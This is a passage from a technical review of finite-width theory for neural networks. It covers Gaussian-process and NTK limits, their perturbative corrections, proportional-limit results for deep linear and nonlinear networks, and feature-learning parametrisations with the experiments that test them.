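With one training example and a critical network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, *K* = 1 and $\widehat K$ has variance 0.05. Without noise, the formula gives an average $\widehat K$ of 1 + 0.025(*y*² − 1) after learning, where *y* is the target. A target of 3 raises the average to 1.2, a target of 0 lowers it to 0.975, and a target of 1 leaves it unchanged because 1 is already the typical size of the output before learning.

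Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*, proposed this formula for any architecture with a linear output layer, squared error and a Gaussian process limit. They call the general statement a conjecture, because they could not show that the series is a valid asymptotic expansion or bound the terms left out. For deep linear networks, they confirmed the formula with a direct perturbative calculation and found a simple result. With one output, critical weights and no noise, the average kernel of hidden layer ℓ is

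$$K+\frac{\ell}{n}\big(yy^\top-K\big).$$

In layer ℓ, the kernel moves a fraction ℓ/*n* of the way from the similarity of the inputs to the similarity of the targets. The network's representations of two images with the same label therefore become more similar, and the effect is twice as strong in the second layer as in the first.

In linear networks with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 MNIST images by Langevin sampling, the measured changes matched both the 1/*n* scaling and the factor of two. No one has a closed formula for the covariance in deep nonlinear networks, so experiments there support the theory only qualitatively. In ReLU networks with a narrow middle layer, the kernels of that layer and the next kept their learned changes no matter how wide the other layers became, as the linear theory suggests.

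### A test on networks trained with noisy gradients

Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*, tested the first finite-width correction to a network's predictions. They trained with full-batch gradient descent, weight decay and added noise, and averaged the outputs over time once training had settled. If the outputs range over their whole distribution during that time, this average equals the Bayesian prediction, whose infinite-width limit uses the NNGP kernel.

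Write *U*/*n* for the fourth cumulant of the untrained network's outputs. The first correction to the mean prediction is

$$\frac{1}{6n}\sum_{\alpha,\beta,\gamma}\big[U(x,x_\alpha,x_\beta,x_\gamma)\big]_\perp\Big(c_\alpha c_\beta c_\gamma-3(\Gamma^{-1})_{\alpha\beta}\,c_\gamma\Big).$$

The bracket acts on *x* and is the same subtraction as in the gradient descent solution, with Γ in place of the kernel matrix. The correction again has one part that is linear in the targets and one that is cubic.

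In the first experiment, networks with one hidden layer trained on too few examples to learn a quadratic function accurately. With enough examples, the networks and every reasonable theory would all have been close to the true function, so their agreement would not have tested the theory. At widths above about 500, the squared difference between the networks and the Gaussian process fell as 1/*n*², and for quadratic activation functions the correction reduced this difference by more than a factor of ten. Below a width of about 100, the correction made the prediction worse.

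Naveh and colleagues also calculated how the correction depends on the number of examples, *P*. With the noise held fixed, it grows in proportion to *P* for small training sets and eventually falls as 1/*P*. For large training sets, the correction depends on the targets only through the errors that the Gaussian process still makes, so it shrinks as the Gaussian process learns the function.

The last experiment tests convolutional networks without pooling. At infinite width, these have the same kernel as networks that use separate weights at every image position, so the limit loses the benefit of weight sharing. The fourth cumulants of the two architectures differ, so the benefit can return at order 1/*n*. On CIFAR-10, a finite convolutional network trained with this noisy method outperformed its Gaussian process, and approached it as the number of channels grew. The method excludes large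 learning rates and early stopping, so the advantage does not depend on them.

### Why the series runs in P/n

The first-order formula sums over pairs of training examples, so the sum can grow with *P* while the covariance shrinks only as 1/*n*. A linear network with one hidden layer and critical weights illustrates the case where *P* and *n* are comparable.

For any fixed vector *t*, $t^\top\widehat K\,t$ has the same distribution as $g\;t^\top K\,t$, where *g* is the average of *n* squared Gaussians of variance 1. These distributions determine the joint distribution of the outputs, so the network's outputs at all *P* inputs are distributed like those of the infinite-width network multiplied by one random factor $\sqrt g$. Before training, *g* has mean 1 and variance 2/*n*.

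To learn from the targets, we multiply the density of *g* by the probability of the targets given *g*:

$$g^{\,n/2-1}e^{-ng/2}\;\times\;g^{-P/2}e^{-PR/2g},\qquad R=\frac1P\,y^\top K^{-1}y .$$

The number *R* compares the targets with what an infinitely wide random network would produce. It averages 1 for targets drawn from that network and is larger for targets that are bigger or vary more abruptly. When *n* and *P* are both large, the product has a sharp peak at the value *u* that satisfies

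$$1-u=\frac Pn\Big(1-\frac Ru\Big).$$

If *P*/*n* is tiny, *u* is 1 and we recover the infinite-width limit. To first order, *u* is 1 + (*R* − 1)*P*/*n*. The table compares this approximation with the full solution.

| *P*/*n* | *R* = 4, full | *R* = 4, first order | *R* = 0.25, full | *R* = 0.25, first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
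| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 31 | 0.27 | −6.5 |

The last entry is impossible, because *u* multiplies a variance. Adding higher-order terms doesn't fix the problem, because the series converges only when *P*/*n* is below 1 for *R* = 0.25, and below about 0.07 for *R* = 4. With 1,000 neurons and 100 examples, *P*/*n* is 0.1, so the series fails to converge for *R* = 4 even though 1/*n* is 0.001.

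The proportional limit avoids the problem by letting *P* and *n* go to infinity together at a fixed ratio. The resulting theory is nonperturbative, meaning that it keeps all powers of *P*/*n* and drops only terms that vanish as both numbers grow.

### Deep linear networks

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved this limit for linear networks of any fixed depth by averaging over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. With critical weights, the equation becomes

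$$1-u=\frac Pn\Big(1-\frac{R}{u^{H}}\Big).$$

Each hidden layer multiplies the kernel by a factor *u*, so *H* layers multiply it by $u^H$. In the noiseless case, this factor cancels from the mean prediction, which is the same at every width and depth, but it multiplies the variance of the prediction. The expected squared error on a new input is the squared error of the mean plus this variance, so a finite network does better than the infinite one when *R* is below 1 and worse when *R* is above 1.

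Li and Sompolinsky call a network narrow when *P* exceeds *n*. The output layer of a wide network can fit the data whatever the hidden weights are, but in a narrow network the hidden weights have to change to fit the data. *u* and the predictions still vary smoothly as *P* passes *n*.

Finite *P*/*n* also makes very deep networks less sensitive to the weight variance. At infinite width, a very deep linear network needs exactly the critical value, $C_W=1$. In the proportional limit, fitting the data adjusts the scale, so the variance of the predictions stays finite and nonzero at large depth whenever $C_W(1-P/n)$ is below 1. With half as many examples as neurons per layer, any $C_W$ below 2 is enough.

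The solution assumes fewer examples than input numbers, since a linear network could not otherwise fit arbitrary targets. It also keeps the depth fixed. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, removed the second restriction with an exact formula for any depth, width and number of examples, for one output and no noise. They found that the limits of large depth, width and data do not commute. When depth and *P* are both large but much smaller than the width, only one combination of the three matters:

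$$\lambda=\frac{HP}{n}.$$

Hanin and Zlokapa call λ the effective posterior depth. In this regime, Li and Sompolinsky's equation reduces to $\ln Q=\lambda(R/Q-1)$, where $Q=u^H$ is the total factor. For *R* = 4, *Q* rises from 1.25 at λ = 0.1 to 2.2 at λ = 1 and 3.6 at λ = 10.

A network with 10 hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.01, so its fluctuations before training are small. With 100 training examples, however, λ is already 1. If *R* is 4, the variance of the predictions after training is more than twice the infinite-width value, and the first-order estimate of four times that value is no more accurate. A small depth-to-width ratio is therefore not enough to justify the expansion after training.

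As λ goes to infinity, *Q* approaches *R*, the value that results from tuning the scale of the prior to maximise the evidence (the probability of the training data under the model). Very deep linear networks with a fixed prior therefore make the same predictions as shallow ones with a prior tuned to the data. Hanin and Zlokapa also show that when *P* is proportional to the width, the evidence is highest at a depth proportional to the width.

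They describe this as perhaps the first principled Bayesian reason to prefer deep networks. The reason is narrow, because depth corrects only the spread of predictions, and only in directions that the training inputs do not cover. The mean prediction still uses the smallest set of linear coefficients that fits the data.

### Nonlinear networks

With a nonlinear activation function, $t^\top\widehat K\,t$ is still an average over *n* neurons, each contributing the square of a weighted sum of its responses to the *P* examples. If many examples contribute to that sum, it should be nearly Gaussian, and the random factor *g* then has the same distribution as in a linear network.

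Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, built their theory on this argument, using a central limit theorem for dependent terms. For one hidden layer and an activation function whose average response is zero, they obtained the linear result with the nonlinear NNGP kernel in place of *K*. They conjecture that this result is exact in the proportional limit, and link it to Student's *t*-processes because the Fourier transform of the output distribution has the form of Student's *t* density instead of a Gaussian.

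They tested it on networks with one hidden layer, using the error function, which is shaped much like tanh, as the activation. On small regression tasks made from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the theory's predictions followed the measured test loss across widths and training-set sizes. The loss rose with width when *R* was below 1 and fell with width when *R* was above 1.

With more hidden layers, the recursion multiplies the kernel by a separate factor at each layer before passing it to the next. With ReLU, multiplying a layer's input kernel by a factor multiplies its output kernel by the same factor, so the result is again one overall rescaling. With the error function as the activation, a larger signal pushes more neurons into the flat part of the curve, so the kernel's shape changes as well.

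In the ReLU experiments with 100 examples and 1,000 neurons per layer, the finite network beat the infinite one only on MNIST with fewer than three hidden layers, the cases in which *R* was below 1. Deep ReLU kernels treat all inputs as nearly alike, so the kernels have tiny eigenvalues. Since *R* contains the inverse of the kernel, it eventually exceeds 1 on any ordinary task as depth increases.

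In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) object that neither Li and Sompolinsky's heuristic extension to ReLU networks nor the work of Pacelli and colleagues (2022) gives a convincing argument for more than one hidden layer. (Rotondo and Pacelli co-wrote both the 2022 and the 2026 papers, so this is partly self-criticism.) The 2026 paper instead makes an explicit assumption, the equivalent Wishart ansatz. A linear layer's kernel is a Wishart matrix, which is a sum of products $vv^\top$ of independent Gaussian vectors $v$. The ansatz is that the main fluctuations of a nonlinear layer's kernel have the same form.

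The result uses at most one number per hidden layer to describe what the network has learned. For error-function networks with 200 neurons per layer on MNIST, the theory explained 99.3% of the variation in training loss and 99.9% of the variation in test error across depths and training-set sizes. Overall agreement was good for up to about ten layers and about a thousand examples.

Two kinds of systematic deviation appeared when the networks were deep and the training set was large. With more than five hidden layers, the sampling also showed metastability, in which networks stay in one region of the posterior for a long time before moving to another. These failures matter because the theory rests on an assumption, and no theorem establishes where it should stop working.

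### What a single factor leaves out

A rescaled kernel seems to describe learned representations poorly. In Zavatone-Veth and colleagues' formula, learning adds the matrix $yy^\top$ to the hidden kernel, and no rescaling of *K* can produce that. Li and Sompolinsky themselves say that a single factor cannot capture how the kernel's statistics change, even in linear networks.

The two descriptions agree about the mean prediction because learning also changes the kernel between a new input and the training inputs, adding *y* times the current prediction at the new input. If we use both changed kernels in noiseless kernel regression, the additions cancel and the prediction stays the same. The hidden layers of a linear network can therefore adapt to the task without changing the network's mean prediction.

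Baglioni and colleagues distinguish the effective kernel, which appears in the formula for the predictions, from the empirical kernel, which one can measure in a hidden layer. The two are equal only in the infinite-width limit. Finding out what a hidden layer has learned requires the empirical kernel, which the rescaling approach doesn't give directly.

The alternative, kernel adaptation, solves for the whole *P* × *P* kernel of each layer. The most likely kernel differs from the NNGP kernel because the targets influence it, an effect that the Gaussian limit neglects. Helias and colleagues present both approaches in their lecture notes. Fischer (2025), in *Mechanics of deep neural networks beyond the Gaussian limit*, derived such kernels for deep fully connected networks and found that they adapt nonlinearly to the target. The adaptation comes from the same fluctuations that finite-width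 corrections describe, and these fluctuations grow near critical initialisation.

Kernel adaptation gives a more detailed description than kernel scaling, but its equations have one unknown for each pair of examples, and Baglioni and colleagues report that they are hard to solve numerically. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the two approaches agree on the training data for a linear network with one hidden layer, under a different output scaling and with one fluctuation term left out. It recommends kernel scaling as the more natural choice for fully connected networks with standard scaling.

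Convolutional networks need more than one factor in either case. Baglioni and colleagues find that learning rescales different pairs of image positions by different amounts, which changes the kernel's shape. Because convolutional networks most clearly outperform their kernels, the accuracy of a single factor in fully connected networks is weak evidence about them.

### A poor starting point

The proportional limit deals with series that converge too slowly. A more basic objection to perturbation theory is that the Gaussian process is the wrong starting point. Dmitry and Lauren, in *Mean field sequence* (2026), argue that correction terms "only work when the Gaussian process has good performance by itself". They point to functions built from several successive steps. Gradient descent learns some of these functions easily, but a Gaussian process needs exponentially many examples to learn them,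 and adding a few terms in 1/*n* does not close that gap.

The large-data formula of Naveh and colleagues supports part of this objection. It computes the correction from the errors of the Gaussian process, so first-order theory is useful when those errors are moderate. If they are small, there is little to correct, and if they are large, the correction is large and the next one probably is too.

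Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *A self-consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, accept the objection and drop the expansion. They show that, for large training sets, the average prediction of a finite network equals that of a Gaussian process trained on shifted targets. The shift depends on all the cumulants of the untrained network and on the errors that remain after training. Those errors also depend on the shift, so the two must be solved for together.

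They tried this on a case where the Gaussian process is a bad model. The input is a list of numbers divided into windows, for example 30 windows of 30 numbers, and the target function applies the same filter to every window. A linear convolutional network has this structure built in, but its Gaussian process amounts to linear regression on 900 unrelated inputs and needs on the order of 900 examples to learn the target. For the finite network, their theory predicts that the required number is proportional to the square root of the input size times the number of channels.

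With 200 training examples for this input, first-order perturbation theory matched trained networks with at least 24 channels, but its predictions diverged rapidly for networks with fewer. Solving the self-consistent equation with only the fourth cumulant prevented the divergence but was still inaccurate below about 25 channels. Including all the cumulants kept the theory close to the measurements at much smaller channel counts, and its accuracy improved as the input size and the number of training examples increased together.

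The second test used a network with quadratic neurons, whose output has a sign constraint that the Gaussian process lacks. For an input of *d* numbers, such a network can learn a suitable target from about 2*d* examples, while the Gaussian process needs on the order of *d*². Solving the self-consistent equations numerically reproduced the threshold at 2*d*.

So finite-width theory can describe networks far from their Gaussian process if it sums the series instead of truncating it. This requires all the cumulants, or good approximations to them, and Naveh and Ringel had exact expressions only for simple models. Their closed equation for the convolutional case also contains a constant that they estimated from the Gaussian process's predictions. The method answers the objection in principle, but no one has shown that it works for the deep image classifiers whose advantage over kernels is largest.

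### Weak regularisation amplifies fluctuations

Even without representation learning, the accuracy of a first-order theory depends on more than width and the number of examples. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (Kim, 2026) studies networks with frozen random hidden layers and a trained output layer. The training penalises large output weights, which has the same effect as adding a constant γ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, just as the Bayesian formula adds the noise variance *T*.

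The prediction contains the inverse of $\widehat K+\gamma$. Expanding that inverse around the average kernel *G* gives a series in $(G+\gamma)^{-1}(\widehat K-G)$, so the relevant quantity is the magnitude *q* of this matrix. In a wide network $\widehat K-G$ is small, but a small eigenvalue of *G* makes $(G+\gamma)^{-1}$ large unless γ limits it.

Suppose *G* has eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001 and the features are Gaussian. At a width of 1,000, the random mixing between the two directions has a typical size of 0.0003. With γ = 0.1, the ratio of this mixing to the smaller eigenvalue plus γ is 0.003, so the first correction should be very accurate. With γ = 0.00001, the ratio is about 3, and the expansion is useless at the same width.

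Kim tested this on functions of one variable with 32 training points, widths from 256 to 2,048 and 6,000 random draws of the features. At γ = 0.1, the first correction reduced the discrepancy in all 126 comparisons, by a factor of at least 10 even when the error bars are read conservatively. When γ varied from 0.001 to 1, the average *q* predicted the remaining relative error well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for training error and 0.95 for test error. For ReLU features and the target |*x*|, the typical relative error in the predicted test error was 8% at γ = 0.005 and below 0.004% at γ = 0.5.

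Predicting test error also requires information that the training set doesn't contain. A correction based only on fluctuations in the kernel between training inputs moved the predicted test error in the wrong direction for all three test distributions that Kim tried. Including the correlation between those fluctuations and the kernel between test and training inputs fixed the prediction.

The experiments are small and keep the hidden layers fixed. But the formulas for gradient descent and Bayesian learning both contain inverse kernels, so the same amplification should affect trained networks too. The amplification also complicates any simple rule based on *P*/*n*. In Kim's fits, enlarging the training set reduced the correction to the training error at γ = 0.01 but increased it at γ = 0.2.

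## Infinite-width limits that learn features, and their corrections

The corrections described so far all start from a limit in which training leaves the hidden layers unchanged. That limit follows from how the output and the learning rate scale with width. With a different scaling, even an infinitely wide network learns features, and finite width then mostly adds error.

### Dividing the output by n

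Take the network with one hidden layer from the NTK calculation, but divide its output by *n* instead of $\sqrt n$:

$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

All weights still start with variance 1. The derivative of *f* with respect to any one weight is now about 1/*n*, so with a fixed learning rate the output would barely change. We therefore multiply the learning rate by *n*. Each weight then moves by about *n* × 1/*n*, and both this movement and the total change in the output are of order 1. A hidden preactivation now moves by an amount that does not depend on the width, whereas under NTK scaling it moved by about 0.01 at a width of 10,000.

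The untrained output is a sum of random terms divided by $n$, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt n$. In the limit, every network starts as the zero function, and the predictions no longer depend on the Gaussian process that described untrained outputs.

The linear example from the NTK discussion shows the difference exactly. With the single input *x* = 1, the output is now the average of $a_jw_j$. If we include the learning rate's factor of *n* in Θ, then Θ is again the average of $a_j^2+w_j^2$, and training conserves $\Theta^2-4f^2$ instead of the $\Theta^2-4f^2/n$ conserved under NTK scaling. A network that starts with *f* = 0 and Θ = 2 and learns *y* = 3 therefore ends with Θ = 6.3 at every width, compared with 2.09 under NTK scaling at a width of 100. A neuron's two weights are uncorrelated at the start, but training raises their correlation to about 0.95 in a wide network.

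Each neuron's weights move at a rate that depends on those weights and on the current training errors. The other neurons affect this rate only through their average, which determines the errors. At infinite width, we can replace the list of neurons with a probability density over their weights and follow how the density moves. Physicists call this a mean-field description. Several groups developed it for networks with one hidden layer in 2018, including Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; and Chizat and Bach. Later work showed that networks in this limit, unlike those in the NTK limit, can learn low-dimensional structure in the inputs, with error bounds that do not depend on the full input dimension.

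### Deep networks

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, asked which scalings give a usable limit in a network of any fixed depth. They let each layer's initial weights and learning rate scale as powers of the width $n$. Some of these scalings make signals or outputs grow without bound as $n$ increases, and others prevent training from changing the output. Yang and Hu discarded both kinds and classified the rest by an exponent $r$, where training changes the last hidden layer's signals by about $n^{-r}$.

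The network learns features in the limit if *r* is 0 and trains as a linear model with a fixed kernel if *r* is positive, with no intermediate regime. The proof covers tanh and a smooth approximation to the ReLU, for training times that do not grow with the width. NTK scaling has *r* = 1/2, as does the standard parametrisation in software libraries once the learning rate shrinks as 1/*n* to keep the outputs from diverging.

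Among the scalings with *r* = 0, Yang and Hu recommend the maximal-update parametrisation, in which training changes every layer as much as possible without instability. The table shows how this parametrisation and the NTK parametrisation depend on width, expressed in terms of the actual weights.

| Weights | Initial variance, NTK | Learning rate, NTK | Initial variance, maximal-update | Learning rate, maximal-update |
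|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | *n* |
| Between hidden layers | 1/*n* | 1/*n* | 1/*n* | 1 |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/*n* | 1/*n* | 1/*n*² | 1/*n* |

With one hidden layer, this is the mean-field scaling above. The middle row shows that small relative changes in the weights can produce large changes in the hidden layers. At a width of 10,000, a weight between two hidden layers starts at about 0.01 and moves by only about 0.0001, or 1% of its size. Because the initial weights are random, their 10,000 terms of size 0.01 partly cancel and add up to a preactivation of about 1. The changes line up with the incoming signals, so their 10,000 terms of size 0.0001 add up without cancelling, also to about 1.

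Yang and Hu argue that the kernel limit is a poor model of practice because it makes pretraining useless. In a common form of transfer learning, practitioners train a network on one task, keep its hidden layers and fit a new output layer to another task. The result depends on the hidden layers only through their kernel, which training doesn't change in the kernel limit, so pretraining has no effect on the result.

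"Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks" tests the feature-learning limit on Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from text, and on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters to classify from a few examples each. The limit can be computed exactly for both tasks. It outperformed the NTK and all the finite networks tested, whose performance approached the limit's as their width increased. In the Word2Vec limit, the vectors for US cities and states formed separate groups, while the NTK vectors looked random.

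The classification also shows that no scaling in this class has an infinite-width limit described by the NTK equation with added higher-order terms, which would make each step's change in the output depend nonlinearly on the slope of the loss. At fixed depth, the weakly nonlinear training that Roberts and Yaida describe exists only at finite width.

### A family that joins the two limits

Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, derived a similar set of scalings from three requirements: hidden signals should have the same order of magnitude in every layer, every layer should contribute comparably to the NTK, and one training step should change the output by order 1. These requirements leave one free parameter, *s*, between 0 and 1. Relative to NTK scaling, the variance of the output weights is smaller by a factor of $n^s$, the overall learning rate is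 larger by the same factor, and the output layer's learning rate is unchanged. Setting *s* = 0 gives NTK scaling, and *s* = 1 gives the maximal-update parametrisation.

In the linear example, training now conserves $\Theta^2-4f^2/n^{1-s}$, so the kernel changes more as *s* increases. For deep networks, Yaida finds that the leading amount of representation learning is proportional to

$$\frac{L}{n^{1-s}} .$$

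At *s* = 0 this is the depth-to-width ratio. The random variation of the NTK between initialisations is of order *L*/*n* at every *s*. Under NTK scaling, a network therefore can't learn more features without also becoming more random, but a larger *s* separates the two effects. The table gives their orders of magnitude for a network with 10 layers of 10,000 neurons. The last column shows how much deeper the network must become to keep learning features at the same rate if its width grows a hundredfold.

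| *s* | Random variation | Representation learning | Increase in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 100 times |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 times |
| 1 | 0.001 | 10 | none |

When the quantity in the third column is small, perturbation theory works as it does in the book. At *s* = 1 this quantity is at least of order 1 at any width, so the Taylor series cannot be truncated and the theory needs other methods. The dNTK's correlation with the output, the smaller effect in the book's formula, stays of order *L*/*n*, while the ddNTKs' effect is of order $L/n^{1-s}$ and dominates for any positive *s*.

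Yaida's results are consistent with Yang and Hu's theorem, which assumes fixed depth. At fixed depth, every *s* below 1 gives a frozen kernel as the width $n$ grows, but representation learning survives for every *s* if the depth $L$ grows as $n^{1-s}$. For *s* strictly between 0 and 1, the random variation disappears in this limit, and the dynamics remain solvable by perturbation theory when $L/n^{1-s}$ is small. Yaida describes this as a limit missing from the literature. The derivation covers fully connected networks with smooth activation functions. It does not show which *s* performs best, and Yaida doubts that one value would be best for every problem.

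### Fluctuations around a network that learns

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated the finite-width corrections to a feature-learning limit for networks of any depth. They collected the outputs and kernels at all training times into a list *q*, whose probability density over random initialisations at width *n* is proportional to $e^{nS(q)}$ for some function *S*. As *n* grows, the density concentrates at a single *q*, which gives the infinite-width training history. At finite width, the curvature of *S* at that point gives fluctuations with a variance of order 1/*n*, and the higher derivatives shift the average by order 1/*n*.

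The expansion is still in 1/*n*, but it starts from a limit that already includes learned features, however much the kernel has changed. The parameter γ sets how strongly the network learns features. The output is divided by γ*n* and the learning rate is multiplied by γ²*n*, so γ = 1 gives the scaling above and γ close to 0 gives a static kernel.

With a static kernel and a single training example, networks with slightly different Θ learn the example at different speeds. Their outputs on that example drift apart at first, then converge as all the networks fit it. With feature learning, differences in the errors also feed back into the kernel.

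The linear example shows how this feedback can reduce the kernel's variation across initialisations. At a width of 100, the initial kernel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, or 10% of the mean. After the network learns *y* = 3 with γ = 1, the kernel is close to $\sqrt{\Theta_0^2+36}$, where $\Theta_0$ is its initial value. Its mean is then about 6.3 and its standard deviation 0.06, or 1% of the mean. The relative variation falls because the part of the kernel that comes from the data is the same for every initialisation and much larger than the random part.

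Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same effect in 1,000 tanh networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, trained on a single example. By the end of training, predictions at a test point varied less across networks with larger γ. In a deeper linear network, stronger feature learning could temporarily increase the variance of the training error, because randomness accumulates from layer to layer. However, the variance of the final kernel was still smaller relative to its squared mean.

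Finite networks can still agree with the infinite-width limit when the learning rate is large. In many networks, the kernel or the curvature of the loss grows during training until it reaches the largest value at which the steps are stable, then oscillates around that value. Theorists call this the edge of stability. In networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, the infinite-width equations reproduced the oscillation, and the variance between networks shrank during the oscillation.

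The corrections here also depend on the number of training examples *P*. In a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs, the average shifts by order 1/*n*, but the variance adds an error of order *P*/*n*, since every example adds a direction in which the outputs can fluctuate. The leading correction fails once *P* is comparable to *n*, as in the expansion around the Gaussian process. When each example is used only once, the input dimension replaces *P*.

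Bordelon and Pehlevan trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at several widths, with eight networks per width. Wider networks performed better, and averaging the outputs of eight narrow ones did not remove the difference. Most of the remaining difference was in training speed. After they rescaled time separately for each width, the training curves of the averaged networks coincided. The fitted speed was linear in 1/*n* at large widths but needed a quadratic term below about 100 channels.

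The full calculation is infeasible for realistic training runs. With $T$ training steps and $P$ examples, the matrix of fluctuations has about $T^4P^4$ entries, which is already $10^{16}$ for 100 steps on 100 examples.

### When more data exposes the randomness

A finite network can match its infinite-width limit on a small training set but perform worse than the limit on a larger one. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, measured when this happens. They trained ReLU networks of depth 3 to learn polynomials, and controlled the strength of feature learning by scaling the output. For each setting they trained 400 networks, one for each combination of 20 training sets and 20 initialisations. Averaging over initialisations shows how much of the error comes from their randomness.

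They define the onset as the training-set size at which averaging removes half the error. It grew roughly as the square root of the width $n$, so a hundredfold increase in width raised it only about tenfold. For this task, the infinite-width NTK's error falls as $1/P^2$ with training-set size $P$, while the variance of a finite network's kernel is of order $1/n$. Ignoring constants, the two are equal when $P = \sqrt n$, which is about 32 at a width of 1,000.

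The square root is specific to problems on which error falls this fast. If the infinite-width error fell only as $1/\sqrt P$, the same argument would put the onset near *n*². Image classifiers typically learn at such slow rates, so the polynomial results show that finite width can limit performance at small $P$, but they don't provide an estimate of the onset for image data.

Networks that learned features strongly reached the onset later. They also outperformed the infinite-width NTK on intermediate amounts of data, but with enough data they too performed worse than it. Atanasov and colleagues show that, for networks close to a static kernel, the first finite-width correction always increases the expected squared error once the network is wide enough. In that regime, finite width adds randomness but hardly any representation learning.

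### Do networks of practical width agree?

If ordinary networks are close to a feature-learning limit, widening them further should change little. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this with the maximal-update parametrisation in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. Their main experiments repeated little or no data, so that memorising the training set would not distort the comparison. They used the widest network they trained to approximate the infinite-width limit.

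| Task | Architecture | Width at which training curves nearly agree | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M, a set of 5 million small images | Residual network | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet photographs | Residual network | 512 | Four passes |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | Transformer | About 4,000 | One pass |

All three widths are within the range that practitioners use. Beyond the agreement in loss, the networks' outputs on individual test inputs approached those of the widest network, as did their hidden-layer kernels and the transformers' attention patterns. In the residual networks, the distribution of preactivations started out Gaussian and became clearly non-Gaussian during training, but was nearly the same at different widths. A theory that treats departures from the Gaussian only as finite-width effects would not account for this. When Vyas and colleagues repeated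 comparisons with the NTK parametrisation, networks of different widths did not agree in this way.

These results support the view of the critic of Roberts and Yaida's book that the parametrisation is to blame when networks get worse as they widen. In the experiments of Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, the networks that got worse with width used NTK scaling. With maximal-update scaling and fresh data, wider networks did better.

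On ImageNet and on text, narrow networks followed the wider ones at first and then fell behind, so a network needs more width to stay near the limit for longer. Random initialisation explains only part of the gap, because a single wide network outperformed an average of many narrow ones, so narrowness also changes the average prediction. In a small model with a nearly static kernel, the kernel's eigenvalues hardly depended on width. But in narrower networks, more of the target function lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn. The final kernels of the CIFAR-5M networks showed the same pattern.

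Late in training, the loss on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 closely followed $Cn^{-\beta}+D$, with *C*, *D* and β fitted separately for each task. First-order perturbation theory around the feature-learning limit predicts β = 1 for every task, but the fitted exponents differed from 1 and from each other. So the power law supports the existence of a limit, but the leading 1/*n* correction does not describe how these networks approach it.

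Vyas and colleagues found an exception to the pattern that wider networks do better. When they trained networks repeatedly on 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels, some averages of narrower networks had a lower test error than averages of wider ones.

### How much structure survives infinite width

Finite networks may be able to learn some functions that an infinite-width limit cannot, even if the two agree on a few data sets. This does happen with kernel limits. One example is parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is odd or even. A small network can compute parity, but the number of examples that kernel methods need to learn parities provably grows faster than any fixed power of the number of input bits *d*. Theorists treat such growth as out of reach for large *d*.

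Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied Bayesian learning in the mean-field limit. They proved that, at fixed depth, an infinitely wide network can learn a function of *d* bits from polynomially many examples exactly when some network of polynomial width can. Both are possible exactly when a network of polynomial width can compute the function with small error.

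Their measure of a function's difficulty is the reduced entropy,

$$s_n=-\frac1n\log\Pr(\text{a random network has error at most }\varepsilon),$$

which they take to its infinite-width limit. If $s_n$ is 5 at a width of 1,000, the probability of drawing an accurate network at random is $e^{-5000}$. Untrained outputs tend to zero in the mean-field limit, so Bayesian learning with a fixed amount of noise would have nothing to select from. Vaintrob and Hänni instead let the weight of the data grow in proportion to the width, which makes these extremely rare networks count.

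The proof turns a small network into a wide one by cloning neurons. The simplest version replaces every hidden neuron with *k* identical copies and divides the weights leaving each copy by *k*, which leaves the output unchanged. Exact copies have zero probability under random weights, so the proof allows the copies to differ slightly. The negative log-probability per neuron of drawing such a network at random then stays polynomial in the width of the small network.

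Constructing a small network from a wide one requires sampling neurons, which is difficult because training may have spread what the network learned thinly across a huge number of directions. Vaintrob and Hänni show that for functions of low reduced entropy, a limited number of directions matter. They keep the sampled neurons' actual behaviour in those directions and replace the rest with fresh random noise, which barely affects the output. The resulting network has polynomial width and nearly matches the infinite one on every input.

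This rules out a large class of advantages for either kind of network, but not smaller ones, because widths of $d$ and $d^{10}$ are both polynomial and the powers in the theorem can depend on the depth. The theorem also assumes a bounded activation function and Bayesian learning. Gradient descent might fail to find a solution that has high posterior probability.

### Which limit should a theory start from?

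Simon and colleagues say that many theorists think of practical networks as noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a calculation on a grid approximates a continuous process, where a finer grid takes more computation but gives a smaller error. They call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis. It implies that finite size typically makes performance worse and is worth accepting only because it saves data, time, memory and computation. Refuting it would require showing that finite size has a general benefit that nothing else can provide. They acknowledge that no one has yet stated the hypothesis precisely.

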